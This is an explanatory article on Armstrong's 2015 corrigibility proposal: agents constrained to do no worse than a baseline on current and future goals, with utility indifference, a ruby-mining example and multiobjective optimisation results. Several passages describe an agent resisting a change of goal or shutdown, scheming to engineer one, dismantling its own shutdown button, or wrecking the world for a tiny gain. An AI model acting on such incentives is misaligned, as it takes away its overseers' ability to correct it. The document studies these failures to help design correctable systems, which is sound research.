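# Agents constrained to do no worse than a baseline agent on two expected objectives

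## What problem was the design meant to solve?

An agent constrained to do no worse than a baseline is a theoretical design from AI safety research. Its designers may soon replace its current goal with another. The agent may depart from the behaviour of a simpler reference agent only if, on average, this serves both its current goal and its likely future goals at least as well. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed the design in 2015 in a short blog post, *Predicted corrigibility pareto improvements*. A commenter objected that such strict conditions leave the agent almost nothing to do except copy the reference agent. Armstrong replied that the reference agent plans on a false assumption, which leaves room to do better. Judging between them requires knowing how the reference agent behaves. That agent comes from utility indifference, Armstrong's earlier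 attempt to make an AI system accept a change of goal.

### Why a maximiser resists a new goal

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent seldom knows exactly which outcome an action will bring, so it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility:

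E(u|a) = Σ P(x|a) · u(x)

Here a is the action, x runs over the outcomes and u is the utility function. An action with even odds of yielding a utility of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so an expected-utility maximiser prefers it to a guaranteed 4. Utility here doesn't imply feelings; it can be a count of rubies in a bank. Utility indifference relies on the fact that adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome doesn't affect the agent's choices, because it changes every action's expected utility by the same amount.

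Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives tractability as one reason for studying agents of this kind. He also cites Stephen Omohundro's argument that any agent able to modify itself would turn itself into an expected-utility maximiser.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why an agent that maximises a utility function u has a reason to keep that goal. Suppose the agent learns that its programmers mean to make it maximise v instead. It judges this change by u. A future in which it keeps maximising u will usually score higher on u than one in which it maximises v, so by that measure it should prevent the change. This holds even if the agent understands that the programmers wanted v all along, because u doesn't depend on what they wanted.

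Armstrong illustrates the same point with a calculation borrowed from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent is evenly split between two views of what is good, baking cakes and causing deaths, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers first, and it will adopt whatever answer they give. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on its current values. If it asks, it expects even odds of baking one cake (worth 0.5 on its current values) or causing three deaths (worth 1.5), for an average of 1, so it doesn't ask. The flaw is that the agent judges its later actions by its current values.

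Scoring later conduct by later values helps but does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the agent in the example could instead make either three cakes or only one death, and it foresees that the programmers will answer "cake". Three cakes are worth 3 to an agent that fully approves of cake and 1.5 to one that half approves, so the agent will scheme to get the question answered, and will give up some value to do so. A designer therefore has to worry both that the agent may obstruct a change of goal and that it may engineer one.

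Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if, despite these default incentives, it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. They list four minimum requirements: the system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off; it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers; it should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them; and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds. Holtman (2019) states the core of this more simply, as an assurance that the agent will not resist when people discover loopholes in its utility function and try to fix them. A decade after Soares and colleagues' paper, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still treated the problem as open. It offers a new construction because, according to its abstract, the literature had yet to specify goals that are both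 corrigible and competitive with the alternatives.

### Compensation for a change of goal

Soares and colleagues reject the obvious fix of penalizing deception and tampering with the off switch, because the agent would still have a reason to look for kinds of interference that the penalty doesn't cover. They then consider an agent with one utility function for normal operation and another that takes over when a shutdown button is pressed, and they prove that the outcome depends on how much utility the designer attaches to shutting down. If the amount is too low, the agent will use resources to keep the button from being pressed. If it is too high, the agent will use resources to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm the programmers. An exact balance removes both incentives, but it is hard to maintain. For example, if a balanced agent wins a lottery, it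 then has a lot to lose from being shut down.

Armstrong had already been working on a way to hold that balance. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI system at the first hint of defection. This achieves little if the system can first take control of the detonator. Designers could make the system believe that nobody will ever press the detonator, but in the 2015 paper Armstrong objects that this event is hard to define in basic terms and that planting a falsehood in a potential superintelligence could have unforeseeable consequences. He proposes leaving the system's beliefs alone and making it indifferent to the shutdown signal, by changing its utility function so that a world where the signal gets through has the same utility as the matching world where it does not.

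The 2015 paper extends this from shutdown to a change of goal. An agent with utility u will receive a signal to adopt utility v. The signal passes through some random process that almost certainly lets it through but has a minute chance of blocking it for good. Write u→v for the event that the signal gets through and u→u for the event that it fails. At the switch, the agent's utility becomes

v − E(v|u→v) + E(u|u→u)

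plus a constant carried over from any earlier switches.

The first term, v, is the new goal. After the switch, the other two terms are constants that don't affect the agent's choices, so it acts as a plain v-maximiser. Subtracting E(v|u→v) removes the score the agent expects on v, because an agent due to receive an easy goal would otherwise try to hasten the switch. Adding E(u|u→u) compensates the agent with the score it could have expected on u if the signal had failed. Without this compensation, an agent with good prospects under u would resist the switch.

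Before the switch, then, the agent can work out what it expects to have afterwards: E(v|u→v) − E(v|u→v) + E(u|u→u). The v terms cancel and E(u|u→u) remains, which is precisely what it expects if the signal fails. It gains nothing by blocking the switch and nothing by causing it. (The formula does need bounded utilities, or at least an agent that can only produce a bounded amount of utility.)

*Proper value learning through indifference*, a blog post by Armstrong, gives a more everyday version. A donor gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation, and a friend would like the money to go to Oxfam. The donor is content to switch if the friend gives £10 to the malaria charity in his place. If he thinks a pound to Oxfam is worth a tenth of a pound to the malaria charity, £9 is enough, because he values his own £10 to Oxfam as much as £1 to the malaria charity. The payment exactly covers the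 loss, so he has no reason to refuse the switch or to seek it.

Armstrong called the original idea "utility indifference" in 2010, and in the 2015 paper he called its extension to a change of goal "value-change indifference". In his blog posts, however, he called the method "corrigibility", including in the title of his 2015 post and in *Double Corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2016), which returned to the formula. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had helped to bring the word into the field, objected in a comment on the 2016 post. The researcher said that MIRI used "corrigibility" for the broad problem of building systems that reason without incentives to deceive or manipulate, and roughly as if they were still under construction, and that the formula was one attempt at that problem, called "utility indifference". Armstrong replied that he should probably adopt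 this usage because it was more prevalent. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) does so, treating corrigibility as a further aim, in which the agent actively helps people to guide it towards better goals.

An agent can fully satisfy the indifference formula and still fail the wider test, because indifference gives it no motive to protect the mechanism for correcting it. Armstrong notes in the 2015 paper that an indifferent AI system might dismantle its own shutdown button if it needed the raw materials.

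### What the indifferent agent ignores

The main theorem of *Motivated Value Selection* is that the agent acts as a pure u-maximiser up to the switch and as a pure v-maximiser after it. Armstrong proves this using three lemmas, two of which describe behaviour that looks odd in an agent that knows the switch is coming.

Lemma 4.3 concerns an agent that will soon maximise v and is indifferent to actions it could take now that would change how well v turns out without lowering u. An action that raises v increases the agent's later score, but it also increases E(v|u→v) by the same amount, which the formula subtracts. The gain therefore cancels out, as would a loss.

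In Lemma 4.4, the agent can gain an amount a of expected u by acting at once, or wait and gain b. The switch happens in between, so an agent that waits will no longer be working for u when the chance to collect b arrives, and will never collect it. An agent that took the switch into account would act at once, however small a was. The indifferent agent waits whenever b is larger than a, because the only term that depends on its choice is E(u|u→u), the expected u it would go on to gain if the signal failed. In that hypothetical future, it remains a u-maximiser and collects b. Armstrong counts this in the design's favour, since the agent will not change its strategy because a switch is approaching.

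The agent can do all this without holding a false belief. Soares and colleagues prove a parallel result for their shutdown version. Until the agent observes whether anyone has pressed the button, it chooses exactly as it would if it believed the button would stay unpressed. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a bet on a coin to explain how true beliefs can produce such behaviour. Someone convinced that the coin can never land heads will bet on tails at any odds. Someone without that belief will do the same if his reward is fixed whenever the coin lands heads, because the bet can't change what he gets in that case.

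Designers sometimes want an agent to ignore its future goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to people who wear them. Half of the visitors are under age. If the robot maximises the sum of its rewards for sorting people correctly and for serving drinks, it gives everybody a wristband, because that has an expected reward of 0.99 per visitor, compared with about 0.5 for sorting them by appearance. A corrective reward of the same form as Armstrong's, given when the robot moves from the door to the bar, cancels the gain from the extra wristbands, so the robot gives them only to people who look old enough.

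The formula removes that pull whether or not it was a temptation, but the resulting losses can be very large. In the 2015 paper, Armstrong grants that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for "a small epsilon of extra value now". He calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", because indifference requires it, but allows that the behaviour may still be undesirable. The behaviour follows from the algebra, since an action that adds a small amount to u adds the same amount to E(u|u→u), and its effect on v cancels.

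Soares and colleagues prove that the agent in their version likewise takes the action that is better for its present utility, however small the advantage and however great the damage to the utility that governs shutdown. In their example, an agent writing control software for heavy construction machinery will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop safely on command. They remark in passing that Armstrong's version avoids this failure. Armstrong does not claim this himself, and refers readers to their paper for the details of the problem.

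The agent can't keep the indifference and drop the recklessness if it must be an exact u-maximiser until the switch, because a true u-maximiser would be just as reckless. Armstrong illustrates the problem with numbers in a later post, *Corrigibility thoughts I*. An agent maximises paperclips, but its operators will almost certainly turn it into a staple maximiser. It can make an investment that keeps its options open and yields 100 units of paperclip value or, after the switch, 100 units of staple value. Or it can secure 101 units of paperclip value by destroying the staple company and most of the rest of the world, which scores −1,000,000 on staples. An indifferent agent chooses the 101. A general preference for flexibility doesn't help, since Armstrong can add an option that leaves the agent an even wider range of results, all of them catastrophic for staples if it secures its 101 paperclips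 and nearly as catastrophic if it does not. He concludes that the agent has to care about staples at least a little from the start, which exact indifference rules out.

### The ruby miner

The 2015 post starts from a milder form of these faults. Armstrong complains that the agent switches too perfectly from goal u to goal v. Before the switch, it does nothing for v, however easy it would be to help, and does not hurry to finish its work on u.

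His example is a mining agent. Its present utility u counts rubies deposited in the bank, and at midnight its designers may turn it into an agent that values sapphires. If it finds sapphires while digging for rubies, it does not collect them for its later self, as expected from Lemma 4.3. It also collects as many rubies as it can carry before going to the bank. That may be an excellent plan for a miner that will always want rubies. But if the switch comes while it is still digging, it will have no interest in depositing the rubies it is carrying, and undeposited rubies add nothing to u.

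So the miner does poorly by both its future goal and its current one. It loses rubies because it plans for a future that it has every reason to think will not happen, not because two goals compete for its time. Armstrong wrote in the comments on the post that the agent acts as if it were certain to remain a u-maximiser for ever, when the real probability of that is likely to be very low.

This miner is the baseline agent, which Armstrong labels A. He wanted a second agent, B, that may use the realistic probability. B could hurry to the bank before midnight and also pick up some sapphires. But if B were free to weigh rubies against sapphires, it might give up one for the other, so Armstrong allowed it to depart from A only by a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one objective better and none worse. The two objectives are the expected value of u and the expected value of w, where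 w is the sum of the possible future utilities, each weighted by the probability of a switch to it.

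## What does the agent maximise, and under which constraints?

Armstrong published the post on 18 August 2015. *New(ish) AI control ideas* (Armstrong, 2015), an index of his proposals, lists it as the only entry under "Pareto-improvements to corrigible agents". The index also states a principle behind the whole collection, that a designer who wants something from an AI system has to define it and then code it, and can't assume that some other approach will provide it automatically. For agent B, this means writing an optimisation problem, with a quantity to maximise and conditions that every permitted choice must meet. The post gives two such problems, and a commenter added a third in a comment that also objected to all of them.

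### The three versions

In the u-maximising version, B does as well as it can by its current goal without lowering its prospects under the future ones:

maximise E(u|B) subject to E(w|B) ≥ E(w|A)

An example is the ruby miner's early trip to the bank. The w-maximising version swaps the two objectives:

maximise E(w|B) subject to E(u|B) ≥ E(u|A)

Here the miner starts to look around for early sapphires. The commenter's combined version imposes both constraints and maximises some mixture of the two utilities:

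maximise u ~ w subject to E(u|B) ≥ E(u|A) and E(w|B) ≥ E(w|A)

The symbol ~ stands for a simple operation such as addition or multiplication.

To compare the versions using invented numbers, suppose the switch to sapphires has a probability of 0.8 and the miner has time for only one trip to the bank that night. A digs past midnight until it has 100 rubies and deposits them only if the switch hasn't happened, so E(u|A) = 0.2 × 100 = 20. B can do the same as A, or it can gather 60 gems in any mix and get to the bank before midnight, where it deposits the rubies and keeps the sapphires. Let v count the sapphires in hand at midnight, and assume that the miner's later sapphires don't depend on the plan, so we can leave them out of the comparison. Then w = 0.8v, and E(w|A) = 0 because A picks up no sapphires before midnight.

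The floor on rubies is 20, although A plans as if it will bank 100, because the constraint uses B's realistic estimate of the switch to calculate what A's behaviour would actually yield. Armstrong's post makes this distinction explicitly. If the floor were 100, B could never leave early for the bank, because no early plan banks more than 60 rubies.

With the floor at 20, the u-maximising B banks 60 rubies and collects no sapphires, while the w-maximising B banks 20 rubies and collects 40 sapphires. Each beats A on one objective and only equals it on the other. Yet Armstrong's post describes a B that collects some early sapphires, banks some rubies and does better than A on both. In this example, only the version that maximises a combination of u and w can do that, and whether it does depends on the operation used to combine them.

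### How one constraint can protect both objectives

The first two versions set a floor for only one objective, but B also does no worse than A on the objective it maximises, provided A's behaviour is among B's options. In the u-maximising version, A's behaviour meets the constraint because it yields exactly E(w|A). B picks the option with the highest expected u among those that meet the constraint, so it gets at least E(u|A). The same argument works for the w-maximising version with u and w swapped. Adding the missing constraint would therefore not change B's choice in either version.

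The proviso could fail, though. Suppose B's planning hardware takes up so much room in the bag that B can't carry out A's plan, and its best alternative banks 15 rubies. The u-maximising B would choose that alternative even though it falls below the floor of 20, because the only stated constraint is the one on w, which it meets. In the combined version no option would be feasible, so the designers would at least discover the fault, and they would have to specify what B does in that case. It therefore seems safer to write both constraints even where one is redundant. The argument also holds only if B judges its own plans and A's by the same beliefs. If the designers set the floor at A's own forecast of 100 rubies, A's behaviour would fall short of it by B's estimate.

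The commenter noticed a smaller flaw in the u-maximising version. If two plans bank equally many rubies and one also brings in sapphires, B has no reason to prefer that one. A tie-breaking rule fixes this by selecting the plan with the highest expected w among those with the highest expected u. The w-maximising version needs the same rule with u and w swapped.

### Adding, multiplying and dividing

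The comment lists three candidates for ~: addition, multiplication, and "the product of A and B divided by the sum of A and B", where A and B are the two quantities being combined, not the agents. The choice matters because a utility function has no natural unit or zero. Multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change an agent's choices. Neither change affects the baseline constraints, because it alters both sides of each inequality in the same way. In Armstrong's post, the symbols stand for particular utility functions, not families of equivalent ones, so the designers have to fix the units before w is defined.

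Because the two objectives are added, B's choice depends on their units. In the example, B would have to give up one ruby for every extra sapphire, losing 1 and gaining 0.8, so it collects only rubies. If the designers had written v so that each sapphire counted as 2, the gain would be 1.6 and B would collect as many sapphires as the floor allowed. B switches from one extreme to the other because the rate of exchange is constant in both cases. Adding a constant to u or w doesn't affect B's choice.

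Multiplication has the opposite weakness. Doubling the value of a sapphire doubles every product, so the ranking stays the same, but moving the zero point of a utility can change B's choice completely. If u counts only tonight's rubies, B maximises the product by collecting 30 gems of each kind. If u also counts 1,000 rubies that were already in the bank, which B cannot affect, one more ruby makes hardly any proportional difference to u, and B collects sapphires until it reaches the floor. Negative utilities are a worse problem, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Suppose A's behaviour is worth −10 on both objectives and B finds a plan worth −1 on both. The product falls from 100 to 1, so B would reject the plan even though it is much better on both objectives.

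The third operation gives half the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is close to the smaller one when they are far apart. For 1,000 and 5, it gives just under 5. B therefore puts most of its effort into whichever objective has the lower number. Which number is lower depends on each scale's units and zero point, so this operation has both of the earlier weaknesses. It is also undefined when the two quantities sum to zero.

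The table shows which of the early plans B chooses under each rule when the floor of 20 of tonight's rubies applies. The rule in the last row uses the product of gains over the baseline and needs a separate explanation.

| B maximises | Original numbers | Each sapphire counts double | 1,000 old rubies count in u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 rubies, 0 sapphires | 20 rubies, 40 sapphires | 60 rubies, 0 sapphires |
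| Product | 30 rubies, 30 sapphires | 30 rubies, 30 sapphires | 20 rubies, 40 sapphires |
| Product divided by sum | 28 rubies, 32 sapphires | 34 rubies, 26 sapphires | 20 rubies, 40 sapphires |
| Product of gains over A | 40 rubies, 20 sapphires | 40 rubies, 20 sapphires | 40 rubies, 20 sapphires |

All these figures combine the two expected values. The comment's formula, read literally, combines u and w in each outcome, and B then maximises the expected value of the result. For a sum this makes no difference, because E(u + w) = E(u) + E(w). For a product it does:

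E(uw) = E(u)E(w) + Cov(u, w)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when u and w tend to be high together. For example, a gamble with even odds of yielding 10 on both objectives or 0 on both has E(uw) = 50, while a steady plan that always yields 6 on both has E(uw) = 36, so an agent that maximises E(uw) takes the gamble. But the gamble's expected value is only 5 on each objective, so B would be giving up expected value on both, which is odd for an agent built to make Pareto improvements. The product of the expected values is 25 for the gamble and 36 for the steady plan, which ranks them correctly.

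### The product of gains, and Nash's bargaining problem

The dependence on zeros disappears if B measures each objective from the baseline. It then maximises

[E(u|B) − E(u|A)] × [E(w|B) − E(w|A)]

over the options that satisfy both constraints. A constant added to u appears in both terms of the first bracket and cancels, so the 1,000 old rubies no longer matter. A change of units multiplies a bracket by a positive number, which multiplies every option's score by that number and leaves the ranking as it was. In the example, with r for the number of rubies B banks, the score is (r − 20) × 0.8(60 − r). It is highest at r = 40, halfway between the floor and the most that B could bank.

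This is John Nash's 1950 solution to the problem of how two people should divide the benefits of cooperating. If they fail to agree, each gets a known payoff, and this pair of payoffs is the disagreement point. Nash looked for a rule that satisfies four conditions. The result must leave no Pareto improvement. It must not depend on the unit or zero of either person's utility. It must treat the two people alike when their positions are symmetric. It must also stay the same if options other than the chosen one are removed and the disagreement point does not change. He proved that the only rule that satisfies all four is to maximise the product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point. For B, u and w replace the two people's utilities, and A's expected results replace the disagreement point. If no departure from A's behaviour suits both objectives, B does what A would have done.

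The rule can also be stated in percentages. B makes a trade when it raises the gain on one objective by a larger percentage than it lowers the gain on the other, so B doesn't need an exchange rate between rubies and sapphires. Close to the best option, a small move that raises one gain by 1% lowers the other by about 1%.

That independence has an unexpected drawback. With a single possible new goal, w is p times v, so multiplying by p only changes the unit, which doesn't affect how B ranks options by the product of gains. A sapphire therefore gets no extra weight for being more likely to matter. The w-maximising version has the same property. The probability can still influence B through the floor, since A's expected number of rubies is higher when a switch is less likely. If the probability were 0.5, A's expected total would be 50 rubies, and B would choose 55 rubies and 5 sapphires. Maximising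 a sum instead would use p directly as a weight, but would require comparable units.

Nash's symmetry condition is also not obviously right here. Nash had in mind two people with equal claims, but a designer might want the current goal to take precedence until somebody changes it. The designer could arrange this by raising the two gains to different powers before multiplying, but would then have to choose the powers. The rule also still needs the constraints, because two losses, like two negative utilities, multiply to a positive number. And it needs at least one option that improves both objectives. If B can gain rubies but can't gain on w, every permitted plan scores zero, so the rule doesn't rank 60 rubies above 20. A complete version would need another instruction for that case, such as maximising whichever objective can still rise.

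### Why not a single constraint on the total?

The baseline constraints are stricter than the simpler requirement that E(u + w|B) be at least E(u + w|A), which would let B do worse than A on one objective if it did well enough on the other. In the example, A's total is 20. If B collects 60 sapphires and no rubies, its total is 48, so it meets the simpler requirement even though the bank gets nothing.

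On a graph of expected u against expected w, the baseline constraints permit everything above and to the right of A's point, including the edges. The single constraint permits everything on or above a diagonal line through that point. This adds two wedges, which Armstrong's design was meant to exclude, where B gains on one objective by losing on the other. In one, B abandons rubies because it will probably want sapphires later, so in practice it has changed its goal before its designers have told it to. In the other, B sacrifices the future goals for a large enough gain in u. The gain needed to offset a loss again depends on the units, so a designer who inflated v could make almost any loss of rubies acceptable.

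### Lotteries over actions

So far B has chosen one plan and carried it out. A policy can also include a lottery, such as tossing a coin to choose between two actions. The lottery's expected result on each objective is the average of the two actions' results, weighted by the probability of each action.

Suppose B has only two options, worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the first number is expected u and the second is expected w. B maximises expected u, with a floor of 0.5 on expected w. Without lotteries, it has to take the second option, which gives an expected u of 0. If it can take the first option with probability q and the second otherwise, the result is (q, 1 − q). The floor requires q to be at most 0.5, so B does best by tossing a fair coin, which gives (0.5, 0.5). If there were also a floor of 0.5 on expected u, neither option would be permitted by itself, and the fair coin would be the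 only feasible policy.

Lotteries enlarge the set of achievable results from separate points to their convex hull, which is the points, the straight lines between them and everything those lines enclose. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2026) studies how this affects a learner that must discover by trial which interventions in a system of causes and effects give the best results on several measures. Its example uses two fair coins and a variable X that, without intervention, is 0 when both coins show 1 and is 1 otherwise. The first measure is 1 when X and the first coin are both 1, and the second is 1 when X is 0. Forcing X to 0 gives average results of (0, 1), forcing it to 1 gives (0.5, 0), and leaving it alone gives (0.25, 0.25).

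Neither way of forcing X is a Pareto improvement on leaving it alone, since each does worse on one measure. But choosing between them with a fair coin gives (0.25, 0.5), which matches the untouched system on the first measure and doubles its score on the second. If the untouched system were the baseline, B could improve on it only by randomising. Elahi and colleagues point out that the best policy that scores at least 0.25 on the first measure must randomise. They also prove that an action is on the frontier of achievable results if and only if no mixture of the other actions does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one.

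An agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum needs lotteries only because of the constraints. Without them, as Elahi and colleagues note, some single action always does as well as any mixture. The same holds for any unconstrained expected-utility maximiser, because the average of several numbers can't exceed the highest of them. Maximising the product of expected gains can require a lottery even when the constraints don't bind. With a baseline of (0, 0), the options (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score zero, while a fair coin toss between them scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. B would strictly prefer the toss to either of its results. Once the coin had landed, B would want to toss again unless it were committed to the first result, so the rule needs extra care when B makes a sequence of decisions.

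The ruby miner gains nothing by flipping a coin to decide what to collect, because it already trades rubies for sapphires at a constant rate. A fair coin flip between collecting 60 rubies and collecting 60 sapphires has the same expected results as collecting 30 of each. The baseline constraints therefore treat the two policies as equal, even though the coin flip leaves the bank with no rubies half the time.

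### What the floor leaves unprotected

The guarantee covers expected values, not particular outcomes. When the w-maximising B banks exactly 20 rubies, it matches A's average, which comes from a 0.2 chance of 100 rubies and a 0.8 chance of none. If the switch doesn't come, B has banked 80 fewer rubies than A would have. A scheme with a 0.01 chance of producing 2,000 rubies, and otherwise none, also meets the floor.

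Whether this is a defect depends on how the designers arrived at u. The standard theory derives a utility function from a person's choices among gambles, so the function already reflects how much that person minds risk. A plain count of rubies doesn't reflect the designers' attitude to risk unless they are indifferent between 20 rubies for certain and that long shot at 2,000. If they aren't, they could let each further ruby add less to u than the one before, which would lower the value of the long shot. They would then have to decide how quickly the amount added by each ruby should fall.

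The second gap arises because w is a total. Suppose the miner has a 0.4 chance of becoming a sapphire collector and a 0.4 chance of becoming an emerald collector, and that A's behaviour would leave it with 10 gems of each kind. Then E(w|A) = 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 8. A plan that yields 25 sapphires and no emeralds scores 10, so B may adopt it, although it leaves a future emerald collector with nothing. The units matter here too, this time for a constraint. If the emerald utility gave each stone a value of 2, A would score 12 and the same plan, still scoring 10, would fail.

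Because w weights each goal by its probability, constraining it gives an unlikely goal very little protection. In Armstrong's paperclip example, wrecking the staple company scores −1,000,000 on staples. That loss would count heavily in w if the switch to staples were almost certain. If the switch had a probability of one in ten million, the same loss would lower w by only 0.1, which a trivial gain on a more likely goal could offset.

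A separate constraint for each possible goal, E(v_i|B) ≥ E(v_i|A), would close this gap. These constraints would not require the v_i to have comparable units, since none would be traded off against another. But each new constraint can only shrink the feasible set, and with hundreds of possible future goals, nearly every departure from A might slightly harm at least one. The constraints would also protect only the goals on B's list. If the designers switched the miner to a goal that B had never considered, B might already have made that goal harder to achieve.

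## When do the constraints leave only the baseline's own action?

The commenter who proposed the combined version thought that none of the three versions would achieve much. A has already picked the action with the highest expected u, so any other action falls short of the floor on u unless its expected u exactly equals that of A's action. The commenter thought such a tie unlikely when payoffs can be any real numbers. Without a tie, the constrained agent can only take the same action as A.

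Armstrong replied that A, which plans on a false belief, doesn't always pick the action that is best for u. But sometimes it does, and then the objection is sound. The objection is also more general than the commenter claimed, because B copies many baselines that don't maximise u.

### The proof

Let a* be A's action and let b be any action open to B, with all expectations calculated from B's beliefs. Suppose that A's action is the best one available for u:

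E(u|a*) ≥ E(u|b) for every b

The baseline constraint on u requires the reverse:

E(u|b) ≥ E(u|a*)

An action b meets both conditions only if E(u|b) = E(u|a*), so B can choose only among actions that tie with A's on expected u. The constraint on w may rule out some of these.

As an example, take a night when the ruby miner's usual plan gets it to the bank well before midnight. A's belief that it will always want rubies then does no harm, and no other plan banks more of them. Suppose the miner has three options:

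| Action | Expected u | Expected w |
|---|---|---|
| Dig straight through (A's choice) | 10 | 2 |
| Stop briefly at a sapphire seam | 9.99 | 50 |
| Make a long detour for sapphires | 8 | 60 |

B has to dig straight through. A brief stop would raise expected w from 2 to 50, but it would also lower expected rubies from 10 to 9.99, and the floor is 10. The constraint would still rule out the stop if it were worth 50 million on w.

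B digs straight through in all three versions, but not always for the same reason. In the w-maximising version, no other action reaches the floor of 10. The same is true in the combined version, so it doesn't matter whether the designers add u and w or multiply them. In the u-maximising version, all three actions meet the only stated constraint, a floor of 2 on w. B could stop at the seam, but it digs straight through because that yields the most rubies, which are its objective. It would do the same with no constraints.

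Lotteries don't help here. If B stops at the seam with probability q and otherwise digs straight through, its expected u is 10 − 0.01q, which is below the floor of 10 for any q above zero, however small. A lottery's expected u is an average over the actions it might select, so it reaches the maximum only if every one of those actions does.

Copying the baseline can lose much more than a few sapphires. Armstrong's paperclip maximiser, for example, can gain 101 units by wrecking the staple company, or invest for 100 units of whatever it values after the switch. B knows that the switch is coming, so it expects hardly any paperclips from the investment. Both A and B therefore expect wrecking the company to be the best action for u, and B takes it in all three versions. The baseline constraints don't prevent this, because they only guarantee that B does no worse than A, and A wrecks the company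 too.

### How likely is an exact tie?

A lemma in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a precise form to the commenter's remark about real numbers. It concerns agents that collect rewards as they move between states of the world. Let x be a list of numbers that records how much a policy visits each state, and let r list the reward for each state. The policy's value is the sum of each visit number times the matching reward, written xᵀr. Another policy, with list x′, ties with it when

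(x − x′)ᵀr = 0

If x and x′ differ, the reward lists that solve this equation form a hyperplane. With two states this is a line, which has no area, and with three it is a plane, which has no volume. A continuous distribution over rewards therefore gives the hyperplane probability zero.

A finite list of n policies contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each pair ties with probability zero, so the probability that at least one pair ties is also zero, and a single policy is best with probability one.

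The commenter contrasted this with payoffs from a finite set, where ties can be common. If three actions each independently get a whole-number payoff from 1 to 10, with every number equally likely, at least two share the highest payoff about one time in seven. Rubies also come in whole numbers, but the constraints compare expected values, and the probabilities used to calculate them can be any fraction.

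### What B does when there is a tie

Suppose the brief stop causes no loss after all and is worth (10, 50). The w-maximising B now makes the stop, and so does the combined B, whichever operation it uses. Adding gives 60 for the stop and 12 for digging straight through, multiplying gives 500 and 20, and dividing the product by the sum gives about 8.3 and 1.7.

The u-maximising B could choose either A's action or the other one, which has the same expected u and a higher w. Both have the highest expected u and meet the floor on w, so B's choice depends on how the designers programmed the search. The commenter's claim that B would still choose exactly what A chose is therefore too strong. If B goes through its options in the same order as A and keeps the first of the best ones, it will copy A, as the commenter expected. If it picks at random among the best, it will make the stop half the time.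 Here the floor on w does have some effect, since it would exclude a tied action worth (10, 1), which a plain u-maximiser might have taken.

Optimisation theory calls an action efficient if no available action is a Pareto improvement on it, and weakly efficient if no available action beats it on every objective. When the stop is worth (10, 50), digging straight through is weakly efficient but not efficient. The u-maximising and w-maximising versions each optimise one objective while setting bounds on the others. Ehrgott's lecture slides *Multiobjective Optimization Theory* (2007) present a theorem by Chankong and Haimes that any solution to such a problem is weakly efficient, and that it is efficient if all solutions give the same result.

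The theorem's converse also holds, so an action is efficient if and only if some set of bounds makes it a solution whichever objective the designer optimises. The proof uses the action's own results as the bounds, just as Armstrong's constraints use A's. With two objectives, A's behaviour is therefore efficient exactly when it solves both the u-maximising and the w-maximising versions of the problem.

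### Baselines that already give w some weight

The copying result doesn't require A to be a u-maximiser. An action meets both baseline constraints exactly when, by B's beliefs, it either matches A on both objectives or is a Pareto improvement on A's behaviour. If B has no Pareto improvement available, A's behaviour is efficient, and B can only copy it or choose another action with the same expected value on both objectives. This also holds for the versions with a single constraint, provided B can do what A does.

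B also copies A when A gives some weight to w, for example if A maximises E(u) + k·E(w), where k is positive and A has the same beliefs and options as B. A Pareto improvement on A's action would raise one term and lower neither, so its total would be higher and A would have chosen it already. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper about the computer design of structures, gives the theorem for any number of objectives. The solution with the best weighted sum is efficient if every weight is positive, but the theorem guarantees only weak efficiency if some weights are zero. Armstrong's baseline gives w no weight, so B may still be able to raise E(w) when several actions tie for the highest E(u).

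In the three-action example, A's choice depends on k as follows, and B copies it every time.

| Weight k that A gives to w | What A does, and so what B does | Expected u | Expected w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than about 0.0002 | Dig straight through | 10 | 2 |
| From there to 0.199 | Stop briefly | 9.99 | 50 |
| More than 0.199 | Make the long detour | 8 | 60 |

With k = 0.001, the designers get the brief stop that the commenter's argument ruled out, but it comes from A, and B adds nothing. The constraints preserve whatever trade-off A makes between the two objectives, sensible or not, so a designer who can already build a well-balanced baseline has no use for B.

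*Using Scalarizations for the Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) gives the same result for any strongly monotone function, which here means one that rises whenever one objective improves and none gets worse. The product of two expected gains is strongly monotone as long as both gains are positive. The result also means that designers can't keep getting better agents by repeating Armstrong's procedure. Suppose B has used the combined version with such a function, and the designers build an agent C that takes B as its baseline. Any option that improved on B's choice would also have improved on A's, so B could have chosen it and would have scored higher. C can therefore only copy B if it has the same beliefs and options.

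Soland (1977), in *Multicriteria optimization*, characterised efficient solutions in general terms nearly forty years before Armstrong's post. According to the abstract of the journal version, *Multicriteria Optimization* (1979), a solution is efficient if and only if it maximises some strictly increasing function of all the objectives, subject to a lower bound on each. The result holds without assuming convexity or continuity. The commenter's combined version is a problem of this kind, with A's results as the lower bounds, if the combining operation is strictly increasing.

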